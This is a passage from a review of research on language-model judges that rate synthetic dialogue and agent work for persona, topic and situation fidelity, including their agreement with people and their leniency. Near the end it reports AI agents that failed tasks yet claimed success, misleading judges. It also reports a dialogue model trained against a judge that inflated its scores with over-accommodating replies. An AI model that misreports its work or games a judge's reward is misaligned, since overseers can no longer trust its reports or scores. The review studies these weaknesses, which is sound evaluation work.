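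Separate scores still help identify which part of a reply is wrong. People marked the wrong components in 450 replies, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with PRISM's scores from Llama 3.1. For 75% of replies in the easy test and 63% in the hard one, the component with the lowest score was one that people had marked as wrong. PRISM requires the judge's token probabilities, so it is easier to use with open-weight models than with proprietary ones.

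### Is the wrong reply really wrong?

All of this assumes that the answer key is right. In the easy test it almost certainly is, because a warm reply contradicts a profile that describes a cold person. But the Big Five traits are separate dimensions, and a person can be both agreeable and extraverted. A model playing an extravert wrote Eesha's invitation to dinner, but the invitation is also generous and full of thanks, so a judge could reasonably give it a 4 for agreeableness.

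Li and colleagues argue that changing the trait makes a case inconsistent "by construction", but it only guarantees that the reply had a different origin, not that it is inconsistent. On the hard test, graduate students gave correct cases an average rating of 4.21 and wrong ones 2.24, so most of the wrong cases looked wrong to them. But they rated the correct case above both wrong ones in only 75% of groups, compared with 98% on the easy test, so some of the hard test's answers are debatable.

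This makes 75% a fairer target for a judge than 100%. On the pairwise measure, GPT-5.4 falls about 12 points short of people, which is a weakness, but a smaller one than its group accuracy suggests. Part of the gap could come from the calculation. If Li and colleagues averaged the three students' ratings before comparing cases, those averages would have tied less often than a judge's single whole-number ratings.

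Mara's near miss resembles the easy test in that gushing is close to the opposite of being blunt. But a Big Five profile contains a single trait, while Mara's specification also includes her age, her career, her sister and the birthday, and the near miss gets all of those right. Neither test measures whether a judge can notice one broken trait among several correct facts.

### Recognising who is speaking

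*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives judges a related task. The judge sees a line from a known character, a reply from an unknown one, and profiles of the possible speakers, usually four. It states how likely each candidate is to have given the reply. The wrong candidates usually have profiles similar to the real speaker's. Of the 28,565 cases, 26,208 come from English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from videos in which experts explain a subject to people ranging from children to fellow experts.

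The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put the right candidate first in 68.8% of cases. Most other models scored between 40% and 60%, and people were right 90.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are not yet good enough to evaluate role-play, because a judge must be able to tell who is speaking before it can credibly assess how well the speaker stays in character.

The cases are much harder than ordinary dialogue, though. Zhou and colleagues began with more than 110,000 and discarded replies shorter than 25 tokens because they reveal little about the speaker. They also discarded every case where one model, Qwen-max, gave the right candidate a probability above 50%. This removed trivial cases, such as those where someone says the speaker's name, but it also means that low scores are partly a result of the filtering. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered every discarded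 case correctly, its accuracy on the original pool would have been about 92%. The true figure would be lower, because nobody could reliably identify the speaker of a reply like "Exactly." Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have made the test especially hard for Qwen and similar models.

The human figure comes from a different set of questions. Twenty students answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative choice, because questions that a strong model gets wrong should be hard. The result shows that people can easily solve some problems that judges can't, but it doesn't show how people would do on the full test. Of the 50 questions, 45 came from novels, and the students were right on those 93% of the time. On the three from screenplays, they were right 60% of the time, about the same as Gemini 2.5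 Pro's score on all the screenplay cases.

A few of the published examples also have faults. One lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates. Another marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer, but the accompanying explanation supports choosing his son Tyrion. If the full test has many such errors, they lower every model's score.

Two lines of dialogue also provide very little evidence of who is speaking. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) compared systems that identify speakers in 22 English novels from long passages that include the narration. A system based on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, was right for 89.8% of quotations overall and 81.8% of those where the narrator didn't indicate the speaker. The tests are too different to compare directly, but these results suggest that PersonaEval is difficult partly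 because it gives so little context.

Groundedness judges rarely have to identify a speaker, because synthetic dialogues label each line. The judge knows that Mara is speaking and has to decide whether she sounds like herself, which it can do without being able to distinguish her from three other blunt, retired nurses. So judging groundedness doesn't strictly require role identification, but some mistakes in PersonaEval are still worrying. In one case, Harry Potter is thinking about how Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% probability and Ron 10%, reasoning that the reply was too measured for Ron. It relied on tone and overlooked the more direct evidence of whom Harry was talking to. A judge that did the same with Mara's call could easily misread her relationship with her sister.

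Identifying the speaker isn't enough either. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) trained a judge to match film characters to one of three biographies. On human-written dialogue, it was right 91.4% of the time when it was also given the other speaker's lines and biography, but only 62.1% when it was given just the target character's lines. When it was given just the target's lines from dialogue generated by an untrained Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 97.1% of the time. The generated characters were easier to recognise than the human-written ones, probably because they copied their biographies. The speaker used at least one rare word from the biography in 41% of the generated dialogues, compared with 6% of the human-written ones. By this standard, the near miss, in which Mara mentions her retirement from nursing, would be easier to recognise than the grounded reply.

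PersonaEval's published results stop at models from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the best judges can do now.

### Errors planted in persona descriptions

*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clear comparison between how well judges agree with people and how well they detect errors. The system simulates households' financial decisions using personas based on survey data. Six people and two language-model judges, DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash, rated 100 of these personas against the survey records, giving separate scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, avoidance of unsupported claims, coverage of nine important financial facts, internal consistency and overall fidelity.

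Both judges came within one point of the average human score in 94.0% of 500 comparisons, but a program that always gave a 5 would have matched people just as well as GLM did. People gave the personas an average of 4.225 for overall fidelity, and GLM's average was 0.775 higher, which makes exactly 5. GLM's average also works out to 5 for each of the other four aspects, so it must have given all 100 personas a 5 on everything. DeepSeek's averages were 4.99 or 5.00.

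Li, Wang and colleagues then planted one error in each persona and left the survey record unchanged. A quarter of the personas got a changed fact, a quarter an unsupported addition, a quarter an omission of one of the important facts, and a quarter an internal contradiction. This table shows how often each judge lowered the relevant score by at least one point, and how often that score ended up at 3 or below:

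| Planted error | DeepSeek, lowered | DeepSeek, 3 or below | GLM, lowered | GLM, 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed fact | 72% | 64% | 100% | 91% |
| Unsupported addition | 44% | 0% | 96% | 79% |
| Omission | 8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction | 76% | 44% | 96% | 96% |

DeepSeek and GLM looked nearly identical on the original personas but differed greatly in how well they detected errors. DeepSeek lowered its coverage score for 2 of 24 omissions, and GLM did so for all 24. If 4 were the passing score for the relevant aspect, DeepSeek would have rejected 27 of 99 faulty personas (27% specificity) and GLM 88 of 96 (92%). The individual percentages are rough, with about 25 personas per error type, but chance couldn't plausibly explain a gap this large.

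GLM was less precise about what was wrong. When a persona contained a contradiction, GLM often lowered the persona's other scores too. Only 58% of them stayed at 4 or above, compared with all of DeepSeek's. Some of this may be justified, since a contradiction usually makes one of the two statements inaccurate. Still, a low score from GLM is better evidence that a persona has a fault than of which fault it has.

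GLM caught nearly all the planted errors, yet it gave perfect scores to the original personas, which human raters had criticised. The raters may have been too harsh. Or the planted errors may have been more obvious than the ones a model makes by itself, in which case 92% overstates how many natural errors GLM would catch.

These were descriptions of people, and omissions matter differently in dialogue. A financial profile that leaves out a household's debts is incomplete, but Mara can leave out her nursing career and remain in character. In a dialogue, the omissions that matter are usually failures to do what the specification requires, such as two sisters never planning the birthday. A judge can notice this only by keeping track of what should have happened. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested a parallel case in medicine by planting faults in records of AI agents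 carrying out clinical tasks. The task's original grading program caught 91% of faults overall but accepted all 38 records in which an agent had skipped a laboratory check. A majority vote of language-model judges caught 87% of faults, and adding a program that checked each required step raised this to 97%.

### Topic and situation

Far fewer tests with known answers exist for topic and situation than for persona. The evidence on topic mostly measures whether judges agree with people. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), for example, a judge assessed which of two replies stayed more on topic, and it agreed with one of the researchers in 75 of 80 cases. This is encouraging, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge would notice a subtle departure from the topic, as GLM's row of 5s shows.

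Such tests wouldn't be difficult to make. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) describes a general method in which a model rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the judge's criteria but keeps its subject and structure. In Mara's call, a rewrite could break the situation by having Mara apologise for missing the visit when it was her sister who missed it, or break the topic by having them plan their mother's move to a smaller flat instead of her birthday. The judge shouldn't know that an error is coming, however, because a groundedness judge has no such hint. *RankJudge* (2026) plants a single flaw in one of two conversations about the same material, but its prompt states that exactly one response is faulty.

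The closest thing to a test of situation comes from research on personal assistants. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri et al., 2026) contains 403 scenarios in which a user who has talked to an assistant several times makes a new request. Each scenario has one reply that uses the earlier conversations properly and one that contains a planted error. In the paper's main example, a user who used to want only online options now prefers a mix of online and in-person ones. A reply that still insists on online options relies on real but outdated information about the user. This is similar to a dialogue that gets a character's facts right but misunderstands what those facts mean in the present scene.

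The judge sees one reply at a time. It decides whether the reply is right, neglects information that it should have used, or uses information that it should have ignored. Four judges and two people rated the same 100 scenarios:

| | Neglected information, caught | Misused information, caught | All errors caught | Right replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 70% | 68% | 26% |
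| GLM-5 | 58% | 60% | 58% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58% | 53% | 55% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 33% | 29% | 1% |
| People, average | 94% | 56% | 76% | 5.5% |

The total also includes errors that combine neglect and misuse. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6, but the public version of the paper leaves out its individual results, so stronger judges may do better than these four.

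People were far better at noticing neglected information, which is again a kind of omission. They also caught more misuse than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B did. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 caught more misuse than people did, but they also wrongly flagged more of the good replies. Kimi K2.5 wrongly flagged about a quarter of the good replies, while Qwen3-32B accepted nearly all of them and most of the bad ones.

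These figures somewhat understate how often the judges noticed that something was wrong. A judge got credit only for naming the right kind of error, and across the full test, judges labelled 26.6% of the replies that neglected information as misusing it. A judge that only had to pass or fail each reply would have been right about those. The answer key is also imperfect. When people checked 100 of the planted errors, 12 were not what the researchers had intended. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues corrected those, but the other 303 scenarios didn't get the same check.

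Highlighting the relevant parts of the earlier conversations only slightly increased the share of errors the judges caught, from 66.5% to 70.5% for Kimi K2.5 and from 64.3% to 65.8% for GLM-5. Finding the relevant information was therefore not their main difficulty. They still had to decide whether an old preference applied to the new request and how much weight to give it. If this carries over to dialogue, pointing a judge to the line in the specification about the missed visit wouldn't ensure that it understood why Mara should sound annoyed.

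Judges again gave many ties when they scored each reply separately. The right reply scored higher in 63.0% of pairs, the two tied in 35.9%, and the wrong reply scored higher in only about 1%. When judges saw both replies side by side, they picked the right one 89.0% of the time, so the contrast helped them see differences they often missed when scoring replies separately. Judges of synthetic dialogue usually see one dialogue at a time, which makes a near miss harder to catch.

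## How closely do judges agree with human raters?

Ordinary synthetic dialogue has no planted errors to test a judge against, so researchers usually have people rate some of the same dialogues and compare their ratings with the judge's. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to correlations of about 0.2. When asked whether a speaker has clearly broken a written role, judges seem to agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They do worse on mild departures and on style, and some of the highest agreement figures come from samples where there was little to disagree about.

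### Consistency with a persona

Abdulhai and colleagues made one of the most direct comparisons, because both their judge and their raters checked individual lines against a persona. Their three measures all build on the yes-or-no verdicts described earlier. Let $J(x, y)$ be 1 if the judge considers $y$ consistent with $x$, and 0 otherwise. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$ that are consistent with the persona prompt $P$:

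$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

Line-to-line consistency compares each line with all of the speaker's earlier ones. The minimum in the formula means that a line fails if it conflicts with even one of them:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

For Q&A consistency, a model writes $K$ questions about the persona, such as whether the speaker is comfortable at large gatherings. Each question has a reference answer $a_k$ from the prompt and an answer $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ inferred from the dialogue up to turn $t$. The score is the share of answers that match:

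$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k}).$$

Prompt-to-line consistency is the closest of these to groundedness. Line-to-line consistency can be high even in a dialogue that ignores its specification. If Mara mentions her Saturday shift and later complains about working nights, both lines contradict her retirement but fit each other. Abdulhai and colleagues found that prompt-to-line consistency fell while line-to-line consistency rose in long conversations by two of their models. They suspect that inconsistent lines tend to be consistent with one another.

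Their judge was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For the comparison, thirty people recruited online rated 75 lines from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 6 (completely consistent), after seeing the speaker's background and the conversation so far. Ratings of 4 or more counted as consistent. There were 25 lines each from casual chat, lessons and therapy sessions. Three small models had written 45 of the lines, and models that the researchers had trained to be more consistent had written the other 30. This table gives raw agreement, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) in brackets:

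| | Chat | Education | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and people, prompt-to-line | 74.6% (0.504) | 90.0% (0.697) | 88.2% (0.453) |
| Judge and people, line-to-line | 94.3% (0.470) | 89.8% (0.713) | 89.8% (0.671) |
| Judge and people, Q&A | 49.6% (0.504) | 71.9% (0.459) | 78.2% (0.444) |
| People with each other | 71.3% (0.213) | 70.8% (0.242) | 74.9% (0.259) |

The paper reports an average human-human kappa of 0.303, but that average includes a kappa of 0.497 for Q&A consistency, which is not one of the three tasks. The average for the three tasks alone is 0.238.

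The paper's tables and text report different agreement figures. In the tables, the average kappa is 0.552 between the judge and people and 0.303 among people, but the text gives 0.400 and 0.063. Average raw agreement is 80.0% and 72.9% in the tables, but 76.7% and 69.2% in the text. In both versions, the judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other. But a kappa of 0.063 is barely better than chance. If that figure is right, the judge's agreement with these raters would be weak evidence that its ratings are valid.

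The chat figures for Q&A consistency, a kappa of 0.504 and raw agreement of 49.6%, cannot both describe the same labels. Kappa subtracts chance agreement, so it can never be higher than raw agreement. With only two labels, the limit is even lower. If $p$ is the share of "consistent" labels, Fleiss' kappa sets chance agreement at $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is always at least 0.5, so raw agreement of 49.6% would give a kappa below zero. The kappas for prompt-to-line consistency in chat and Q&A consistency in education are also slightly above their limits of 0.491 and 0.437. Either some of the figures are wrong, or the kappas and the percentages come from different sets of labels.

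Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the judge's kappas were lower for mental health than for education because emotional nuance makes consistency more subjective. But people agreed with each other slightly more about mental health than about the other two tasks, which doesn't fit that explanation. With 25 lines per task, these differences are probably too small to interpret.

### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

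Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that their judge is substantially more reliable than human raters, and the percentages could support that. Suppose every line has a right answer, and each rater independently gets 84% of them right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73, almost exactly the average agreement between raters in the tables. A perfect judge would agree with each rater 84% of the time, and a judge that was right 94% of the time would agree with each rater about 80% of the time, which also matches the tables.

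A judge could agree with the raters just as often without reading anything. If each rater instead passed 84% of the lines at random, two raters would still agree 73% of the time, and a judge that passed every line would agree with each of them 84% of the time. That judge's kappa would be no higher than zero. The reported kappas are all above 0.4, so the judge was probably responding to something real in the dialogue, although the inconsistencies in the paper make it hard to tell how well.

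Disagreement among raters isn't always error. One of the paper's simulated patients is Henry, a construction manager who hides his frustration behind humour and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge failed this line as too vulnerable for Henry. A rater could agree, or could reply that therapy is supposed to get a guarded man to open up a little. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may penalise justified changes in tone.

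Raters could also disagree about Mara. If her sister explained that she had lost her job, and Mara softened, some raters would see a broken persona and others a blunt woman who loves her sister. If they split evenly, no verdict could agree with more than half of them. A low score for the judge on such lines reflects the specification more than the judge, because the specification leaves open how Mara reacts to bad news.

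Other verdicts in the paper look like plain mistakes. One persona, Alex, is an IT technician with severe imposter syndrome who attributes every success to luck. In one line, Alex tells the therapist about feeling on borrowed time, as though one wrong move would bring everything crashing down. The judge failed the line on the grounds that a constant fear of failure is the opposite of self-doubt. But fear of being found out is typical of imposter syndrome, and most people would probably pass the line. The judge failed three of Alex's five lines, for a score of 0.4, though all three seem in character.

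These mistaken ratings are too harsh, and others may be too lenient. An agreement rate counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it can't show whether a judge passes too many dialogues or too few.

### Clear breaches and borderline replies

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models stick to an assigned role when a simulated user pressures them. The roles were a tutor, a financial advisor, a job interviewer, a web agent that manages customer records, and Lord Malachar, the undead villain of a fantasy game. Each role had four written principles, each with descriptions of full adherence, partial deviation and clear breach. Malachar, for example, has to remain menacing. Softening his tone substantially when the player appeals to him is a partial deviation, and agreeing to a truce with the player is a clear breach.

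Under the same scheme, the near miss in which Mara gushes about Saturday would be a clear breach of her bluntness, and a curt reply that forgives her sister too readily would be a partial deviation.

GPT-5-mini judged each of the model's replies against each principle. Four graduate students rated the replies in 80 of the conversations, about 610 turns in all, using the same criteria, with at least two raters per conversation. Overall, the judge agreed with the raters 76.1% of the time, and they agreed with each other 77.0% of the time. On whether a reply was a clear breach, the figures were 90.7% and 91.0%. The judge's agreement with people varied by role:

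| Role | Clear breaches | All deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Financial advisor | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| Web agent | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| Malachar | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Interviewer | 89.8% | 60.5% |

The interviewer has the largest gap between the two columns, which its criteria may explain. The interviewer must not let candidates know how they are doing, so even a brief "nice" or "good example" counts as a partial deviation. A polite "nice" is much easier to miss or excuse than a clear breach, such as the interviewer writing the candidate's answer.

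Clear breaches are also rarer than partial deviations, and this alone can raise agreement. Ghate and colleagues did not report kappa for the human study because most ratings were "full adherence", which makes kappa hard to interpret. Raw agreement is just as hard to interpret in that case. If 5% of the ratings were breaches, chance alone would yield 90.5% agreement, as in the earlier kappa example, which is nearly the same as the figures here. The share of human-identified breaches that the judge also found would be more useful.

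Ghate and colleagues have better evidence for the web agent, because a program could use saved records to check some of its actions, such as deleting a customer's record without asking first. The judge's agreement with the program, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was high for three principles: 0.88 for obtaining consent, 0.86 for following the right policy when instructions conflicted, and 0.89 for protecting confidential values. For the fourth, doing exactly as instructed, kappa was only 0.14. They attribute the low figure to the program, since most breaches the judge reported were skipped steps that the saved records couldn't confirm.

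So a judge can be very accurate when a program can check the breach against a record. The nearest equivalent in dialogue is a contradicted fact, such as Mara's Saturday shift. A program has no such record for checking a change in her tone, and agreement on clear breaches was lowest for Malachar's conversations, where tone mattered most.

The judge reported a clear breach in 13 cases where the raters agreed there was none. In 10 of these, the model had clearly breached the same principle earlier in the conversation, and the judge counted that breach against a later reply. For instance, after a tutor gave away the full solution to an algebra problem, the judge cited the solution again in its verdicts on later turns.

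This mistake doesn't affect a verdict on the whole conversation, which contains a breach either way, but it could badly distort a line-by-line average. In the earlier example, one contradiction in twenty lines gave Mara a score of 95%. If the contradiction came in her third line and the judge also failed every line after it, she would score 10%. The conversations in this study had only eight turns, and longer ones would give the judge more opportunities to make this mistake.

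Ghate and colleagues also found that the judge matched one of the two raters in 53 of the 59 ratings on which they disagreed. But a judge that picked at random would match one of them about 39 times, because two raters who disagree on a three-level scale leave only one level that neither chose. A judge that always chose "full adherence" would match whenever either rater had chosen it, which was probably often.

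A study of simulated users offers another way to see how clarity affects agreement. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, had models re-enact conversations between a user and an assistant, working from a description of the user. GPT-5.4 mini rated from 1 to 10 how faithfully each simulated user behaved like the original one. The researchers then took 100 original conversations with two simulations each, and decided which simulation was more faithful without seeing the scores. The judge had given the higher score to the same simulation in 88 of the 100 pairs:

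| Difference between the judge's two scores | Pairs | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 41 | 80.5% |
| 2 points | 20 | 85.0% |
| 3 points or more | 39 | 97.4% |

When the judge rated one simulation much better than the other, the researchers almost always agreed. Guessing would be right half the time, so 88% agreement is more meaningful than it would be on a set where nearly everything passes.

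On the other hand, the researchers used only pairs to which the judge had given unequal scores. Ties were common in the tests with known answers, and leaving them out raises the judge's measured agreement. If there had been 50 tied pairs for every 100 untied ones, and each tie had earned half credit, agreement would have fallen from 88% to about 75%. The researchers also did the labelling themselves and don't report how often two people agreed, so it's unclear how close 88% is to the best possible result. Simulated users were also judged against an original conversation rather than a written persona, so one could follow its description perfectly and still score badly because the description had left something out.

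### When almost every rating is high

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ES-MemEval*, tested chatbots that give the same person emotional support over many months. GPT-4o rated dialogues from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Two of them, memory and personalisation, resemble groundedness because they concern whether the chatbot's replies fit what it knows about the user. The third, emotional support, is closer to general quality. People then rated 30 dialogue examples for comparison. The chatbot was a Mistral model that either received the user's full history or retrieved the most relevant parts of it:

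| | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 70.0% | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.40 points |
| Retrieved history | 86.7% | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.17 points |

The judge did better on the chatbot with retrieved history when measured by exact agreement and average difference, but much worse when measured by rank correlation and weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement as worse than a small one.

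This is because nearly all the ratings of that chatbot were at the top of the scale. In the main experiment, GPT-4o gave it an average of 4.90 on all three criteria, so at least nine in ten of those scores must have been 5s. The human ratings were also heavily skewed towards the maximum. The earlier example of 100 dialogues had the same pattern, with 92% agreement and a kappa of 0.16.

Chen, Lu and colleagues argue that this ceiling effect explains the low kappa and correlation, and that the exact agreement shows that the judge captures meaningful distinctions. But because the ratings hardly varied, neither the low kappa nor the high exact agreement shows whether the judge is good. The chatbot with the full history is a better test because its ratings varied more, and the judge's kappa for it was a moderate 0.57.

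Abdulhai and colleagues' sample was less exposed to this problem. By their judge's measure, the average prompt-to-line consistency of their three untrained models ranged from 0.51 to 0.96 across the tasks, so raters probably saw a fair number of bad lines as well as good ones. A developer who checks a judge on a random sample from a good generator is more likely to get many 5s and an agreement percentage that looks excellent, as *ES-MemEval* did.

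GPT-4o agreed with people more consistently when it had a reference answer. When it scored answers to questions about the user's past from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, kappa was 0.72 with the full history and 0.69 with retrieval. A source specification is a looser kind of reference. The detail that Mara is a retired nurse is easy to compare with a line of dialogue, but the detail that she is blunt leaves much more to interpretation.

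### Style, intention and overall quality

The evidence for agreement is weakest for style. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. They wanted a judge to compare the model's reply with the real one, so they first compared judges' scores with human ratings on 50 samples. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best judge, but even after extensive work on its prompt, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. The correlations were above 0.5 for whether the two replies meant the same and contained the same information.

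With 50 samples, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true value from about 0.08 to 0.57, so style may not be harder to judge than meaning. It is plausible that style is harder, though, because people can check whether a reply leaves out information more easily than they can decide whether two replies have the same style.

This was also a different task from judging groundedness. Mara could turn down lunch on Saturday in a dozen ways that all suit her, and most would differ in style from the one she actually used. A judge given a written persona only has to decide whether a reply is blunt, not whether it is blunt in the same way as another reply. That should be easier, but the low correlations are a reason to check a judge's verdicts on style separately from those on facts.

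Gandhi and colleagues also showed that agreement can break down once a generator is trained to raise the judge's scores. They dropped intention and style, and rewarded their model for its scores on the two criteria with better agreement. To save money, they used a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores on those criteria correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5. The rewards rose steadily during training. But when people compared 100 of the trained model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, the model never won, down from 36.5% of the time before training. Its replies had become long and over-accommodating, full of needless affirmations.

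When someone uses a judge both to improve dialogues and to report on them, its agreement with people on the original dialogues doesn't establish that it will agree with them about the improved ones. Abdulhai and colleagues, who also used their judge's verdicts as a reward, included lines from their trained models in the human study and report that people's ratings supported the improvement.

The most negative result is for overall quality. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of hundreds of complete conversations by professional script writers, with more than 36,000 human annotations of individual turns. The paper concludes that judges working without a reference text are unreliable because their scores don't correlate well with experts' scores. Combining several judges and other signals improved the correlation by about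 30% in relative terms, which would raise a correlation of 0.30, for example, to 0.39.

UPHELD isn't evidence that judges fail at groundedness. People wrote its conversations, and its raters assessed their quality as conversations, not whether they followed a specification. Professional scripts probably also vary less in quality than dialogues by weak and strong models, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. The result is a better argument against asking judges broad questions, because a judge has much less to go on when deciding whether Mara's call is good dialogue than when deciding whether she stays blunt.

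Agreement with human raters on general quality doesn't validate a judge's groundedness scores, or the other way round. For example, a judge that agrees with people about whether a conversation is engaging might not notice that a speaker described as a retired nurse is going to work. The studies of personas and roles are more relevant, and their results are encouraging for clear breaches, but they tested whether the speaker fit the persona or role. None of these comparisons separately measured agreement on whether a dialogue follows its topic or its situation.

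### Choosing a judge by its agreement

A study can also overstate agreement by testing many judges and reporting only the best. Suppose 13 judges all have a true agreement rate of 80% with people. If their errors are independent, the highest score among them on a sample of 50 dialogues will average about 89%, purely by luck. Judges tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the effect would be smaller in practice, but picking the best would still favour whichever judge happened to suit the sample. Trying many versions of a prompt on the same dialogues and reporting the best has the same effect.

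*DialFork* (2026), a collection of dialogues in which an assistant has to follow a set procedure, tests its judge on tasks that were not used to choose it. The paper compared 13 candidate judges with human annotators on three tasks, including booking a hotel and reporting bank fraud. It selected the judge with the highest average agreement, Qwen3.6-35B, and made no further changes to it. It then measured that judge's agreement with annotators on two other tasks, booking a flight and planning a party, whose procedures the judge had not seen. A persona judge could similarly be chosen on calls between sisters and tested on conversations between strangers, because a judge that recognises bluntness in one character may still misjudge it in another.

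## Do judges pass dialogues that people would fail?

A lenient judge passes many bad dialogues but fails few good ones, so it has high sensitivity and low specificity. Most studies that count these two kinds of mistake separately find that judges tend to be lenient, sometimes very lenient. But some judges are stricter than people. Also, nearly all the measured error rates come from tasks other than dialogue, such as checking feedback on students' code.

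### Why accuracy hides leniency

As in the earlier example of 100 dialogues, a judge that passes everything looks accurate when nearly all the dialogues are grounded. If $g$ is the share of grounded dialogues,

$$\text{accuracy} = g \cdot \text{sensitivity} + (1-g) \cdot \text{specificity}.$$

When $g$ is close to 1, specificity hardly affects the result.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and had 14 models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models that wrote it, and about 7.5% of it was invalid. Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias. More than a quarter of the invalid items were passed by all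 14 judges.

A judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity would be about 91% accurate on this material. It would pass 94.4% of the feedback when 92.5% deserved to pass, an error of about two percentage points. But if only half the feedback were valid, the same judge would pass 85.5% of it. Leniency therefore inflates the scores of weak generators most, making them look closer to strong ones. It also weakens filtering, since this judge would keep three-quarters of the invalid feedback in either case.

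Researchers define leniency in different ways. In an early definition, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, assume that a judge reaches the right verdict with probability $P_c$ and otherwise guesses, passing the answer with probability $P_+$. A $P_+$ above 0.5 means that the judge is lenient. This gives

$$\text{sensitivity} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+, \qquad \text{specificity} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

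The judges compared answers to 400 trivia questions with reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo had a $P_c$ of 0.87 and a $P_+$ of 0.69, giving a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. Llama 2 70B had a $P_+$ of 0.99 and a specificity of only about 66%. One small judge, JudgeLM-7B, was strict, with a $P_+$ of 0.19.

Thakur and colleagues also found that the judges whose verdicts were closest to people's made more wrong rejections than wrong acceptances. This is consistent with the judges' leniency scores, because a judge can be more likely to misjudge a wrong answer and still make more mistakes on right ones if right answers are common enough. Under the paper's guessing model, this happens when the share of right answers exceeds $P_+$. That is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo, whose $P_+$ is 0.69. It is less likely for Llama 3 70B, whose $P_+$ is 0.90, because some of the answers came from small models,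 so the guessing model is probably only a rough description of that judge.

### Unfinished work that looks finished

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on whether they could tell if an AI agent had completed a task on a computer or phone, such as editing a file or finding something on a website. There were 1,019 records of agents' attempts. For each one, the judge read the agent's reasoning and actions and saw the last five screenshots. Three people labelled each record, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The agents had failed in 57% of the records, so a judge couldn't do well by passing everything.

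The researchers also picked out 284 hard records, mostly ones that the human labellers had disagreed about. Many were failures that looked like successes. These are the results for five of the judges, in percent:

| Judge | Sensitivity, all | Specificity, all | Sensitivity, hard | Specificity, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 88.9 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 45.5 |
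| GPT-4o | 96.8 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 | 46.3 | 98.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 47.7 | 64.6 |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge and had almost no bias toward passing or failing dialogues. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the few strict judges. Qwen3-VL-30B caught nearly half of the failures overall but almost none of the hard ones.

Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which made up two-thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, or about two to one for the strongest judges. Part of this imbalance arises because the records contained more failures than successes, so even a judge with no bias either way would make about 1.3 wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection.

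Many of the agents that failed claimed success at the end. When Sun and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning and actions from what the judges read, 22.7% of verdicts changed, about three times as many as after any change to the screenshots. They conclude that judges rely heavily on the agent's own account, so a confident final claim can mislead the judges.

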